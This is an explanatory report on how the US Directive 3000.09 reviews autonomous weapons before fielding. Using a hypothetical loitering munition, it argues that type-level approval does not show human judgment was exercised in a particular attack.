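# Pre-fielding reviews of autonomous weapons and human control in particular attacks

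## Who approves an autonomous weapon and who decides to use it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some have existed for decades, such as warship guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves and the Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys radar transmitters, which Israel has had since the early 1990s. Newer designs cover more kinds of target and terrain. Some governments review the design, test results, operator training and legality of such weapons before their forces may use them. Commanders then decide when and where to use them, within their orders and the law of war, the part of international law that governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

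Reviewers finish assessing an autonomous weapon before anyone has planned a particular attack with it. This limits what a government can show by citing its reviews when asked whether people remain in control of the weapon.

The United States has made its procedure public in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which specialists usually cite as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Donald Trump signed an order on June 5, 2026, to have the directive rewritten. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a 90-day deadline. In late September, after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still described the reviews in their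 2023 form. The definitions and approvals below come from the 2023 text.

### Who selects the target

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a vehicle after a pilot has picked it out.

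The user of an autonomous weapon system supplies a general description, such as the radar signal of a certain type of vehicle, and the weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to that description. The Harpy is a fair example, though Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls it only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one that a person monitors. For example, a ship's gun of this kind opens fire without waiting for permission, but a sailor can stop it.

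The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous use depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense uses it to mean a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. If an operator picks three radars from recent aerial photographs and sends a weapon to hit those three, the use is semi-autonomous, but it becomes autonomous if the same weapon is sent to hit any radar of that type within a 20-kilometer box. Just Security gives the real example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on each target. A weapon built with both modes counts as autonomous for the American reviews.

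### From proposal to fielding

The Plover, a weapon invented for this example, is a loitering munition. This small aircraft carries a warhead and circles over an area until its sensor detects the signal of an enemy air-defense radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. Nobody steers it after launch.

The military service that wants the Plover must first get permission to develop it from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. This is the first half of the senior review, which some autonomous weapons don't need. The ship's gun is exempt because it defends a crewed vessel against sudden missile attacks and a sailor supervises it. The Plover searches for targets to destroy, so no exemption applies. The weapon isn't finished at this stage,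 so the three officials review its design, a concept of how troops would use it, plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. This stage produces a decision and a file that supports it.

Engineers build the Plover and the service tests it. Test and evaluation means trials that measure how a weapon and its operators perform. The Plover's trials would involve flights over a range with real and decoy transmitters, jamming, and crews with the normal training. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for the realistic trials and checks the results of the programs that office oversees. The testers learn how often the Plover found the right transmitter and how often it dived on the wrong one under the conditions they managed to create, and they record this in the test report.

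Lawyers then complete the legal review, which asks whether the Plover can lawfully be used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires this check of every state that has joined the treaty. The United States has not ratified it but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, as Wood and Hamilton note. The reviewing lawyers have the test reports and an account of the weapon's normal or expected uses, and they write an opinion. (States disagree about how far such an opinion must go into the rules on individual attacks.)

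The last step is approval for fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use rather than for tests or exercises. Even prototype Plovers count as fielded once a unit at the front has them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman decide again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They now have evidence from a working weapon, its training program and its manuals. Their approval covers certain missions, surroundings, targets and enemy countermeasures, and a Plover that differs substantially in any of these, or in its algorithms, needs a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

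Wood and Hamilton separate the three kinds of review by the question each answers. Lawyers ask whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, the senior officials ask whether it satisfies policy, and testers establish what it can do. All three groups draw on much the same evidence, all of which concerns the Plover as a type.

### From orders to a strike

Suppose a war begins two years later. A senior commander, with legal advisers, issues written rules of engagement, which state when, where, against what and on whose authority troops may use force. These rules are the record of the commander's decision. For the Plover, they might permit strikes on air-defense radars north of a certain river but require a general's approval for any strike within two kilometers of a town. The commander knows the enemy's equipment and the political limits of the war but has no particular radar in mind.

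A colonel who is planning an air raid then decides to send Plovers ahead of the bombers. The mission order assigns four of them to attack one type of radar in a box of 20 by 15 kilometers, from 02:00 to 02:40. A reconnaissance aircraft saw two such radars in the box the previous afternoon. Both radars are mounted on trucks. There is also a village in the southern corner of the box.

The colonel has to apply the law's three rules on attacks to this box on this night. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and call the attack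 off if it turns out to be unlawful. The mission order will show the coordinates, the times and the type of radar, but it may not show how the colonel assessed the risk to the village.

At 02:05 a lieutenant loads the settings and launches the Plover. Once activated, it can select and strike a target without further human action. Before launching, the lieutenant has the order, a status display and any news received since midnight, and can query the launch if something looks wrong. The launch equipment logs the settings and the time.

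At 02:31 one Plover detects a signal that fits the description and dives. No person chose to attack that particular radar at that moment. The unit has a record of what triggered the dive only if the Plover was transmitting its sensor data, because any record on board is destroyed with the munition. If the Plover had been designed with a video link and a way to abort, it would have been an operator-supervised weapon, and the lieutenant's choice to let the dive continue would have been another human decision.

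By morning the unit has sent up a strike report. Two Plovers hit radars, six minutes apart, and two found nothing and destroyed themselves when their time ran out. The report's writer knows the results only as far as a later photograph shows them, and may know little about the colonel's reasons. The directive does not prescribe what a mission order or strike report must contain, but it provides for collecting data from weapons in service, mainly so that testers can confirm that later changes have not weakened the safety features.

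The two hits were two engagements, because an engagement is one application of force to one target or target group. Lawyers differ on whether they were also two attacks. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any violent act against the enemy, whether in offense or defense, but doesn't specify how to count a weapon that strikes several times, or several weapons that one person launches together. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, addresses this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It treats each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages something as an attack, and holds that the attack begins at activation, because nobody can make a legal assessment after that point. It still allows a commander to weigh each strike's advantage in light of a larger operation,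 and gives the example of loitering weapons that attack radars as part of an assault on an air-defense system. The ICRC would therefore put the start of both of the Plover's attacks at 02:05.

### A type of weapon and a particular attack

The senior officials, testers and reviewing lawyers made their decisions about a type of weapon years before the war, without any knowledge of the village. The colonel and the lieutenant made theirs about one attack, and quite possibly neither had read the test reports. The directive links the two groups by requiring commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, training and approval, but this requirement isn't evidence that anyone complied. The approval file for the Plover would be the same whether the colonel had spent an hour on the risk to the village or signed the order without reading it.

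This gap exists for every weapon, including rifles, but it matters more when the weapon selects the target, because no human then decides on the particular thing that will be hit. With a semi-autonomous missile, an operator picks a particular radar at a particular time. The operator may choose badly, but a superior can later ask for an explanation of the choice. With the Plover, the last human decision concerns a box on a map and a span of 40 minutes. The ICRC observes that users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. They therefore have to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make anywhere in the area while it is active, and allow for any change of circumstances they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

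The Plover's target, a military radar, is a military objective by its nature and will still be one half an hour later, whereas a truck that soldiers have borrowed may not be. The colonel's judgment on distinction should therefore still hold. But the judgment on proportionality may no longer hold if the enemy drives the radar into the village at 02:20. The radar would still be a lawful kind of target, but the expected harm to civilians would be quite different, and a Plover that responds only to radar signals cannot detect the houses. The ICRC adds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues during the attack.

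The US government would say that human judgment is present here. Its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right level differs from one weapon and setting to another. On this view, a colonel who draws a small box, allows 40 minutes and keeps the Plovers away from the village has fully exercised judgment well before any radar switches on. That seems right, but it also means that the colonel exercised this judgment in drawing the box, and the officials who approved the Plover had no part in that decision.

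Even when an operator selects the target, it can be unclear what the weapon may attack. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a specific target group, but the directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one after the group has broken up.

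## What the review criteria check before fielding

Section 4 of the American directive lists seven things that senior officials must verify before a military service begins formal development of an autonomous weapon, and seven more before troops receive it. The Plover has to meet both sets of requirements. Neither set applies to weapons exempt from the senior review, such as the ship's gun, or to weapons that a service classes as semi-autonomous because of how it intends to use them.

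The table pairs the fourteen items by subject. Each entry begins with what the item certifies: a property of the design, a test result, a plan, training and doctrine, or a legal finding. The Department of Defense doesn't sort its criteria this way, and some fit two categories.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design: it has the features people need to exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Test result: a demonstration that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this judgment and lawful use |
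| Limits on time and area | Design: the weapon keeps to the limits that commanders and operators intend, or else breaks off or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to anything that isn't a target | Design and plan: the targeting logic and the concept of employment account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | Design: safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features minimize failures | Design and plan: the finished weapon has these features, and a monitoring regime is in place |
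| Testing | Plan: trials under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Test result: an assessment under such conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate item | Training and doctrine: adequate material exists, and operators and commanders use it to understand the weapon |
| Controls and displays | No separate item | Design: trained operators can readily understand them, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
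| AI principles, if the weapon uses AI | Plan: steps to comply with them | Plan: use of the AI will comply with them |
| Law | Legal finding: a preliminary review | Legal finding: a completed review |

Only two of the fourteen items call for the results of trials or demonstrations, and both belong to the fielding review.

The officials work from documents. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, as saying that a working group's job is to "put the paper package together" for them. The group includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists, acquisition staff and officers from the Joint Staff. All of them must be government employees or serving troops, which excludes the manufacturer's staff. The directive does not require the group to include anyone from the regional commands whose forces would use the weapon.

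### What a design must allow

Before development, the officials verify that the design can "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". For the Plover, this would mean a timer, a menu of radar types, and a map on which the colonel's staff can draw the search box. Suppose an early design could search only a fixed circle 50 kilometers across. A commander who wanted to hit the two radars could not have kept it away from the village, so the officials should have sent it back. By applying this criterion, officials can therefore catch a serious fault years before anyone is at risk. But "allow" refers only to what a design makes possible, so the Plover could meet the criterion even if the colonel never studied the map.

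The officials also judge the design against the "envisioned" way of planning attacks. They may assume a staff with fresh photographs and several hours to work, but a colonel could use the same map with only 20 minutes and a photograph from the previous afternoon.

The item on time and area requires the weapon to complete its engagements within limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must either break off or get more input from an operator. Because breaking off is enough, this item does not require a radio link to a weapon in flight. The Plover passes because it destroys itself when its time runs out. The standard is the commander's intention, so a Plover that stays inside a carelessly drawn box also meets it.

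The officials assess risks to bystanders by considering the design together with the concept of employment, the plan for how troops will use the weapon. The Plover's sensor can't detect houses, but its developers can still satisfy the officials if the plan requires units to keep search boxes away from villages. This division of labor is sensible, since an artillery shell can't detect houses either, but it leaves the safety of any particular village to a decision the colonel has yet to make. The officials approved the Plover on the assumption that somebody would exercise judgment later, so their approval isn't evidence that anybody did.

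The criterion on failures depends on how the directive defines minimizing them. Failures can come from human error, jamming, decoys or software faults, among other causes, and minimizing them means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. It's hard to see how a review could work otherwise, but officials who approve the Plover accept that some Plovers will hit the wrong thing. The directive gives no figure for how many. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds, which the colonel who launches four Plovers may not know.

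### What changes before fielding

By the second review, engineers have built the weapon, and the key phrase becomes "demonstrated to allow". Officials look at the weapon's capabilities together with its controls, doctrine, training and the procedures units follow.

The directive doesn't define a demonstration. For the Plover, the obvious one would be an exercise where ordinary crews plan and launch attacks on decoy radars. Evaluators would check whether the crews can find the information they need, set the box correctly and recognize when they shouldn't launch. If the crews do well, the officials know that people with this training can exercise judgment with this equipment, which is much better evidence than a drawing. However, the exercise tests only the crews who take part, and the colonel may have joined the unit a year later.

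The demonstration also has to show that troops can obey rules of engagement that are applicable "or reasonably expected to be applicable". The officials must guess, because nobody has yet written the rules for a future war. They might expect a rule that permits strikes on any air-defense radar outside a town, while the actual rule requires a general's approval for strikes within two kilometers of a town. Nobody would have tested the Plover under the actual rule, but a crew could probably still comply by drawing the box well clear of every town. If the commander instead forbade strikes on radars parked beside civilian vehicles, no setting would help, because the Plover can't detect the vehicles and the crew can't see what it has found. When the actual rules are issued, someone has to compare them with the expected ones to judge how far the demonstration still applies.

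The fielding list has no separate entry for limits on time and area or for risks to bystanders, but other requirements in the directive partly cover them. The general policy requires tests and training to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon keeps to its limits. The fielding tests must also be consistent with the possible consequences of unintended engagements, which by the directive's definition include unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things near the target. But the only item that expressly weighs the concept of employment against risks to bystanders applies earlier, when the weapon is still mostly a design. If the service later relaxed its plan for keeping Plovers away from villages, the officials would have to catch the change under another heading, such as lawful use.

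The testing criterion requires trials to "assess" performance under realistic conditions, but that word does not set a minimum level of performance. The trials must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The drafters evidently expected some faults to appear only after fielding.

One item comes close to describing what people do. It requires the service to have adequate training, procedures and doctrine that are "used by system operators and commanders to understand" the weapon's autonomy and its limitations. Officials could check this from attendance records and examinations. A trained commander should know that the Plover can't detect houses, but the records can't show whether the commander thought of this at midnight with a raid about to start.

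If the weapon uses AI, the service must first have plans to follow the department's five AI principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Before fielding, the officials verify that use of the AI "will be consistent" with these principles, which is a prediction. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. It isn't clear whether a Plover with AI would comply, because the service could withdraw every Plover from its units but nobody could call back one in flight.

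Some evidence suggests that the department struggles to apply these principles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to officials, the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of responsible military AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Neither finding concerns a weapon known to have passed the senior review, so they are better evidence of thin staffing and uneven compliance than of lax decisions by the three senior officials.

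### What counts as appropriate

Much depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the government has deliberately left open. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original directive nor the 2023 version makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who will determine it. The objection about who decides is only partly right, because the three senior officials decide for a type of weapon when they verify the item, as they must before approval. The directive names nobody to decide for a particular attack. The colonel settles the question by acting, and a superior may or may not review it afterwards.

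Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 text replaces "shall" with "will". The group reads "shall" as marking a legal obligation, but a Pentagon official told a briefing for civil society groups that the department was following its style guide and intended no change. If so, little can be inferred from the new wording. Past decisions would be a better guide to how strictly officials read the criteria, but there is almost no public record of them.

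As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by Lawfare. In January 2023, the Pentagon briefed groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon wouldn't comment on specific weapons when asked how it had used the process. That October, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials still seemed to be following an unwritten rule against discussing which weapons the reviews covered. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that American forces had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct statement that they hadn't.

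Outsiders can therefore read the criteria but can't see a completed file. One group of officials might refuse the Plover until it has a video link and an abort command, while another might accept the small box and the timer, and both could use the text to defend their decision. The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon, though Lawfare notes a widespread belief, inside the department as well as outside it, that it does. Approval depends instead on how the officials apply the criteria.

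### What the directive asks of commanders

Paragraph 1.2.b of the directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Paragraph 2.12 adds duties for the combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each part of the world. They must keep to a weapon's testing, training and approval, and they must prevent their forces from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption, unless the senior officials approve.

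A superior can hold the colonel to these duties, but neither paragraph creates a check on individual attacks. Under the directive, the colonel doesn't have to certify that anyone considered the village, no official compares the box with the approved conditions of use, and nobody has to submit anything afterwards.

The directive is stricter about documentation when a service wants to exempt a weapon from the senior review. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's rules require a document recording the decision that the weapon qualifies for an exemption. The service should prepare this document before formal development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't require a commander to give similar written reasons why using the weapon in a particular attack, such as one near a village, was acceptable.

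The directive is a policy about weapons, and the armed forces also plan attacks under other rules. Someone may well check the colonel's plan under those rules, but the senior approval is not that check, although officials sometimes talk as if it were. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, a defense official said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement. "In the loop" usually describes a weapon that waits for a person's decision on each target, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without that decision. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch, which would be true of the Plover but would not show what that person considered.

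### How far the criteria reach into use

A defender of the reviews could reply that this separates approval from use too sharply. Before fielding, the officials examine the training course, the procedures and the controls that the lieutenant will handle, so when they approve the Plover they also approve a way of fighting with it. Suppose the procedures require every staff to mark villages on the map, check the age of its photographs and show the box to a legal adviser, and the crews did all this in the exercise. There would then be good reason to expect that the colonel's staff did it too, and the approval would be indirect evidence about the attack.

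This is partly right, because approval makes it more likely that a given attack involved judgment, just as a driving license makes it more likely that a given driver checked the mirror. The criteria help considerably in judging whether American forces in general have the means to control the Plover. They also matter because a tired staff is unlikely to invent a procedure for protecting villages if the service never taught one.

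The approval supports a conclusion about this attack only if the unit also followed the procedures that night, which no review before fielding can establish. That assumption is least safe in unusual attacks, where the standard procedures fit badly and a commander most needs to think. Here, the reviewers may have pictured radars in open country, but the colonel has two that can be driven into a village.

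The directive also does less to guarantee the colonel's preparation than the lieutenant's. Each service must certify that operators have training in how to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which in the Plover's case means the lieutenant. The service must also maintain training that ensures commanders understand the weapon, but the directive doesn't require anyone to certify them, although the colonel draws the box. The service could also shorten the training course after approval, and the directive doesn't list that as grounds for a new senior review.

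The waiver for urgent military need can cover the whole of Section 4, so a weapon could be fielded before the officials have verified any of the fourteen items. The directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate care would still apply. But a government that relied on the senior review as its evidence of human control would have no approval to cite for that weapon.

Britain's main policy document in this area, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), applies to AI throughout British defense, whether or not it is part of a weapon, and throughout a system's life. It would cover software that recommends where to draw a search box, which the American directive leaves out unless the software belongs to a weapon system. But a Plover that matched radar signals by simple fixed rules, without AI, might fall outside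 JSP 936 and still need the American senior review. JSP 936 also makes designated senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organizations follow the rules. Like the directive, it mainly governs systems and the projects that produce them, rather than a commander's reasons for one attack.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The fourteen items may change. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The Department of Defense amended it in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. In the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) attributed the new version to advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, but said the core was unchanged. Horowitz also said the approval requirements were the same. The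 two items on AI principles must be newer than the 2017 text, because the department adopted those principles only in February 2020. The 2023 version also set up the working group.

In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive by September 3 and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The department already had general deadlines for reissuing its directives, and its *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave them as one reason for the 2023 version, but that version came more than ten years after the original.

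The memorandum doesn't specify new review criteria. The White House requires the update to respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy on AI. Under that policy, the department must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or quicker reviews, but it must also make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. If the department applied that definition to each munition in flight, a Plover with AI would need a radio link it doesn't have. If it applied the definition to the type as a whole, strike reports and a software update might be enough.

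The memorandum's public text doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment". Its section on accountability makes commanders answerable for civil liberties obligations, such as those on censorship and surveillance, and doesn't discuss decisions to attack. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may contain more.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The letter warned of deaths among civilians and friendly troops, and of allies who might close their bases to American forces after an incident. It asked six questions, with answers due by June 26:

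- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets?
- Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate the weapons into causing such incidents?
- What protects civilians in host countries?
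- Has the department briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
- Who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have staff for this?

These questions are about safeguards for whole classes of weapon. None covers how the department would find out whether a commander had exercised judgment in a given attack. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego the following week. Horowitz, who had left government by then, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions to use force into law. Both men spoke before the department had published the update.

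The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) does not seem to have published a replacement for the directive as of early December 2026. In mid-August, its official list of current directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated the directive January 25, 2023 and showed no later change. Wood and Hamilton's late-September account also suggests that the directive had not been replaced, though the department could have issued a change or replacement since then without making it public.

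The Pentagon is setting up a new command to field many more unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and that its mission includes building unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers. The senior officials who conduct pre-fielding reviews may therefore soon have many more weapons to review.

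## Being able to exercise judgment and exercising it

American officials have at times treated their reviews as evidence that people exercise judgment when they use autonomous weapons. One example is the US working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), written for government experts discussing these weapons in Geneva under a UN treaty. Under a heading about "ensuring" appropriate levels of judgment, the paper cites the rule that designs must allow such judgment. It later refers to practical measures to "ensure that personnel exercise" it. These measures include reviews, training and duties for commanders, but the paper recommends that states rely on thorough review processes instead of negotiating new international standards.

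A short argument shows why allowing judgment is not enough:

1. A review before fielding verifies that people are able to exercise judgment over a weapon's use.
2. Whether they exercise it in a particular attack depends on facts that don't exist until then: their orders, the surroundings, the time they have, and what they know and consider.
3. The reviewers do not observe those facts.
4. Therefore, the approval does not show that anyone exercised judgment in that attack.

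The weapon's approval before fielding may have made it more likely that somebody judged the attack with great care, but it doesn't prove that anybody did.

The premise about ability may overstate what reviews can establish. People can judge an attack only if they have a suitably designed weapon, training, information and time. Reviewers can examine the design and the training course, but information and time vary from attack to attack. A well-trained lieutenant with 30 seconds and no recent photographs can't judge much, even if everything in the approval file is true. Reviews are still necessary, because people can't exercise judgment if the weapon's design prevents it. *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, from the Lieber Institute, a research center at West Point, describes the operator as a latecomer who can influence the weapon only if its design permits.

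The American officials themselves distinguish between being able to exercise judgment and exercising it. In their example, an operator has control over every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes it recommends. They conclude that this operator exercises "little, if any, judgment".

The law of war supports the premise about facts that don't exist until the attack. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that they can do so only in context. Similarly, *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, from the Modern War Institute, another West Point center, notes that the law already requires combatants to gather information on the place, the target and the weapon's effects.

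Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, told a UN meeting in April 2015 that humans must apply the rules attack by attack. According to the group, users have less control over a weapon's effects if it operates for longer, covers a wider area, recognizes targets by broader indicators, or works among more people and objects that match those indicators. Reviewers can set limits on the first three, but the number of matching people and objects depends on where and when the weapon is used. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with making "meaningful human control" over individual attacks central to the international debate.

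Facts can also change after an officer authorizes an attack. The United States gives the example of a cease-fire agreed between the authorization and the strike. Hitting the authorized target could then count as an unintended engagement, even though the weapon worked perfectly.

Reviewers don't observe these facts because they finish their work before the attack. They can try to predict them, and a good prediction gives some reason to expect that judgment will be exercised.

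### Two commanders with the same weapon

Suppose officials have approved the Plover for use against air-defense radars on ships and trucks, both on the open sea and on roads.

A commander at sea wants to attack an enemy warship's radar. The commander studies the tracks of merchant vessels, the ferry timetable and the latest satellite pictures, and finds a stretch of sea that is empty apart from the warship. The commander then limits the Plover to that stretch for twenty minutes.

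A commander on land has heard that the enemy moves radars along a highway. An intelligence summary on the commander's desk warns that families fleeing a nearby city have been camping beside the road. Without opening the summary, the commander activates a Plover over the highway for two hours. The families happen to have moved on that morning. Each Plover hits an enemy radar, and no civilian is hurt in either attack.

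The two weapons have the same approval, test report and legal opinion, and the two attacks had equally good results. Someone who knew only this could not tell which commander had read the intelligence.

A fact helps distinguish careful commanders from careless ones only if it is more likely to be present with one kind than the other. Every fielded Plover was approved unless the Pentagon waived the review, so approval is equally likely with both kinds. If nine in ten attacks with approved Plovers involve real judgment, the odds that a given attack did are nine to one, and citing the approval again doesn't change them. The review may well be part of why the share is nine in ten rather than five in ten, but we can't use it to identify the attacks that lacked judgment.

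These commanders differ in where they attacked as well as in how carefully they prepared, so suppose the cases are reversed. An officer at sea copies yesterday's settings without looking at today's shipping, while an officer on land reads every report, learns that the enemy army has closed the highway to civilians, and only then launches. The careless officer now has the safer-looking settings. A short time limit and an empty search area are some evidence that an officer thought about the attack, but an officer can also enter them without thinking.

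At the 2015 meeting, Article 36 asked what guidance reviewers should give their own forces so that a weapon is used only as intended, if they assess it for its normal, intended circumstances and don't consider individual attacks. Written conditions of use would be a sensible answer, and they would make the review more useful to commanders. The reviewers could, for example, have approved the Plover only for roads without civilian traffic. But that condition might not have prevented the careless attack on the highway, because a commander who had not read the intelligence wouldn't know whether the highway met it. Someone has to compare the condition with the road as it is on the day of the attack.

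### Judgment at activation

On the American view, the colonel exercised judgment by drawing the search box. The United States adds in the 2018 paper that a missile that finds its own target carries out a human decision rather than making one. The commander must still make the legal judgments about distinction and proportionality. Automation may improve these judgments if it takes over basic tasks and gives the operator more time to understand the situation.

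Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, develops this view in more detail. With any weapon, there is a moment after which people can no longer influence its direct effects. For a sniper, it comes with the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes when the platform is launched, even though the platform fires its munition later. Roorda calls the human decision to pass this point the central decision, and holds that the person who makes it needs to know at least five things:

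- the situation at the time
- how the weapon will function and what effects it will have
- how the situation could change before those effects occur
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the orders and the law require

A person who isn't convinced that the effects will be acceptable should postpone or cancel the attack, or reduce the uncertainty. Roorda's suggestions include a smaller area, a shorter time, more intelligence and a physical perimeter. The weapon doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the law requires only that the attack comply with it, whether through the weapon's abilities or the way people use it.

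Some scholars, cited in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), reject this and think that a human operator must initiate each attack close to the time it happens. If those scholars are right, no amount of study before launching a Plover would be enough. But the argument about approvals doesn't depend on their claim. The commander at sea made every relevant decision before activation and fully exercised judgment.

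The commander on land also activated a Plover, which is a problem for Roorda's account. The account establishes when a person must judge and who is responsible, but a person can activate a weapon without the thinking that should come first. Roorda accepts this, and writes that once we grant that humans remain in control through the central decision, the real question is how well the person who made it assessed the implications. Of the five things that person must know, reviewers can explain a good deal about how the weapon functions and something about the law, but they can't say what the situation is, how it is likely to change or how good the intelligence is.

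The ICRC also places the decisive assessment at activation, so it disagrees with the United States less about timing than about how much the user must foresee. Judging every possible strike in advance is manageable for the stretch of empty sea, but much harder for a weapon like the Harpy, which can search a region for up to nine hours, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). A commander could study the region thoroughly at midnight and still have little idea who would be there at eight in the morning.

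Better technology may not make this easier. Roorda points out that a more sophisticated weapon could operate lawfully in more complex surroundings, but commanders may restrict it more tightly because they can't predict how it will respond.

### Limits built into the weapon

Some limits hold in every attack because engineers built them into the weapon. The 2018 paper describes sensors that respond only to signals specific to military equipment, such as radio frequencies that civilian objects generally don't emit. The Harpy has an onboard library of enemy radars and attacks only emissions that match it. Whoever chose the library has already judged that such emissions come from military objectives, and that judgment determines what the weapon can attack on every flight. The Plover over the highway could not have targeted a family's tent, however careless the commander was. Reviewers who verify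 such a limit therefore learn something about each future attack.

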